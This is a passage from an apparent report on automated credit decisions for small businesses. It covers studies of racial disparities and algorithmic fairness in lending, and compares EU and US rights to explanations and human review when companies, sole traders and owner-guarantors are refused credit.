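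Automation can reduce racial gaps in business lending. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2021), studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which US lenders made government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic. Online lenders with automated processing made under a fifth of these loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. The pattern was strongest in areas with more racial hostility, and when traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in where firms applied, in their existing bank relationships or in fraud did not fully explain the results. Because the lenders carried no credit risk, the study shows the benefit of reducing human involvement in loan processing but does not test whether a model that predicts default treats firms equally.

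Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, did test default models, on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models used sensitive characteristics. The approval ratio below compares a disadvantaged ethnic and social group with other applicants:

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
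| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model cannot predict an applicant's group from its output. A simpler method, which gives some training records more weight, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. By the rough estimate used earlier for company loans, that drop in AUC would cost the small bank about 77,000 a year and the large one about 15 million.

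A low approval ratio does not by itself prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in risk. But the logistic regression also approved good payers from the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often than other good payers, which is harder to defend. The applicants seem to have been individuals, and 15.2% of them defaulted within a year, so the figures may not carry over to companies. There is still little direct evidence on whether default models treat firms differently depending on who owns them, and the narrower US reporting rule will make such evidence harder to collect.

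### Two refusals under both systems

Suppose the indebted firm from the section on explanations, with a PD of 11.9%, is a limited company with yearly sales of 3 million. A bank's program rejects its credit application without human involvement. The owner had offered a personal guarantee.

In the EU, neither the AI Act's credit category nor Article 22 of the GDPR protects the company. It can ask the bank to explain its rating in writing, and should learn that debt and low interest cover were the problem. If an online platform had refused it, the company might have no right to an explanation. The owner can ask what personal data the lender holds and, if a poor personal score decided the outcome, can try the SCHUFA argument. Because the company's revenue is above $1 million, in the United States it has to write to the bank within 60 days to get the same two reasons. The owner gets no notice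 as a guarantor, because Regulation B's notice rules cover only applicants.

Now suppose the same lender automatically refuses a carpenter who is a sole trader with sales of 400,000. The model uses the business's accounts and the carpenter's own payment history. In the EU, the carpenter can contest the refusal and demand that a person review it. The lender must also explain how it used the data, for instance by showing that without two late card payments the PD would have been 2.9%, below the cut-off. If those payments belong to somebody else, the carpenter can have the record corrected. From December 2027 the AI Act's duties will also apply, unless the lender's system is old enough to be exempt.

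In the United States, the lender must tell the carpenter about the refusal within 30 days and either give the reasons or explain that the carpenter has the right to ask for them. If a personal credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also give a separate notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets the carpenter dispute errors in the report. Neither law entitles the carpenter to have a person reconsider the loan.

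### Whether small companies should have the same rights

If the carpenter forms a company and applies again with the same tools, customers and debts, most of the European rights no longer apply, while the American ones stay the same. This is the best argument for extending individuals' protections to small companies. The owner usually still bears the loss, since banks often ask for a personal guarantee, and a very small company is no better able to challenge a model's decision than its owner was. Small firms' accounts also contain more errors and gaps, which an explanation of the decision would help to expose.

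On the other hand, data protection law exists to protect private life and dignity, which companies do not have. Companies can also adjust their accounts more easily than people can change their payment history, so they might learn from detailed explanations how to get a better score. The Italian study described earlier found little sign of this, but the scoring formula was secret.

Cost is a weaker objection to explanations than to human review. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a year for loans of 50,000 and refuses 4,000. If 1,000 of the refused firms ask for reasons and each answer takes two hours at 60 an hour, the total is 120,000, or 20 for each loan the lender makes. If an officer had to spend four hours on every refusal, the total would be 960,000, or 160 a loan, about a fifth of the lender's yearly income from each loan at a margin of 1.5%. Some lenders would stop making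 small loans. More human involvement could also bring back the unequal treatment that automated processing reduced in the pandemic programme.

There is therefore a good case for every lender giving small companies specific reasons when it refuses them credit, without their having to know an obscure article of banking law. American lenders have done much of this for decades. A right to human review of every refusal is harder to justify, but review would make sense where the firm can point to a wrong figure or a fact that the model lacked. Giving reasons does little against discrimination, however, because a firm told that its liabilities were too high cannot tell whether the lender approved similar firms with different owners, which only data on many applications can show.
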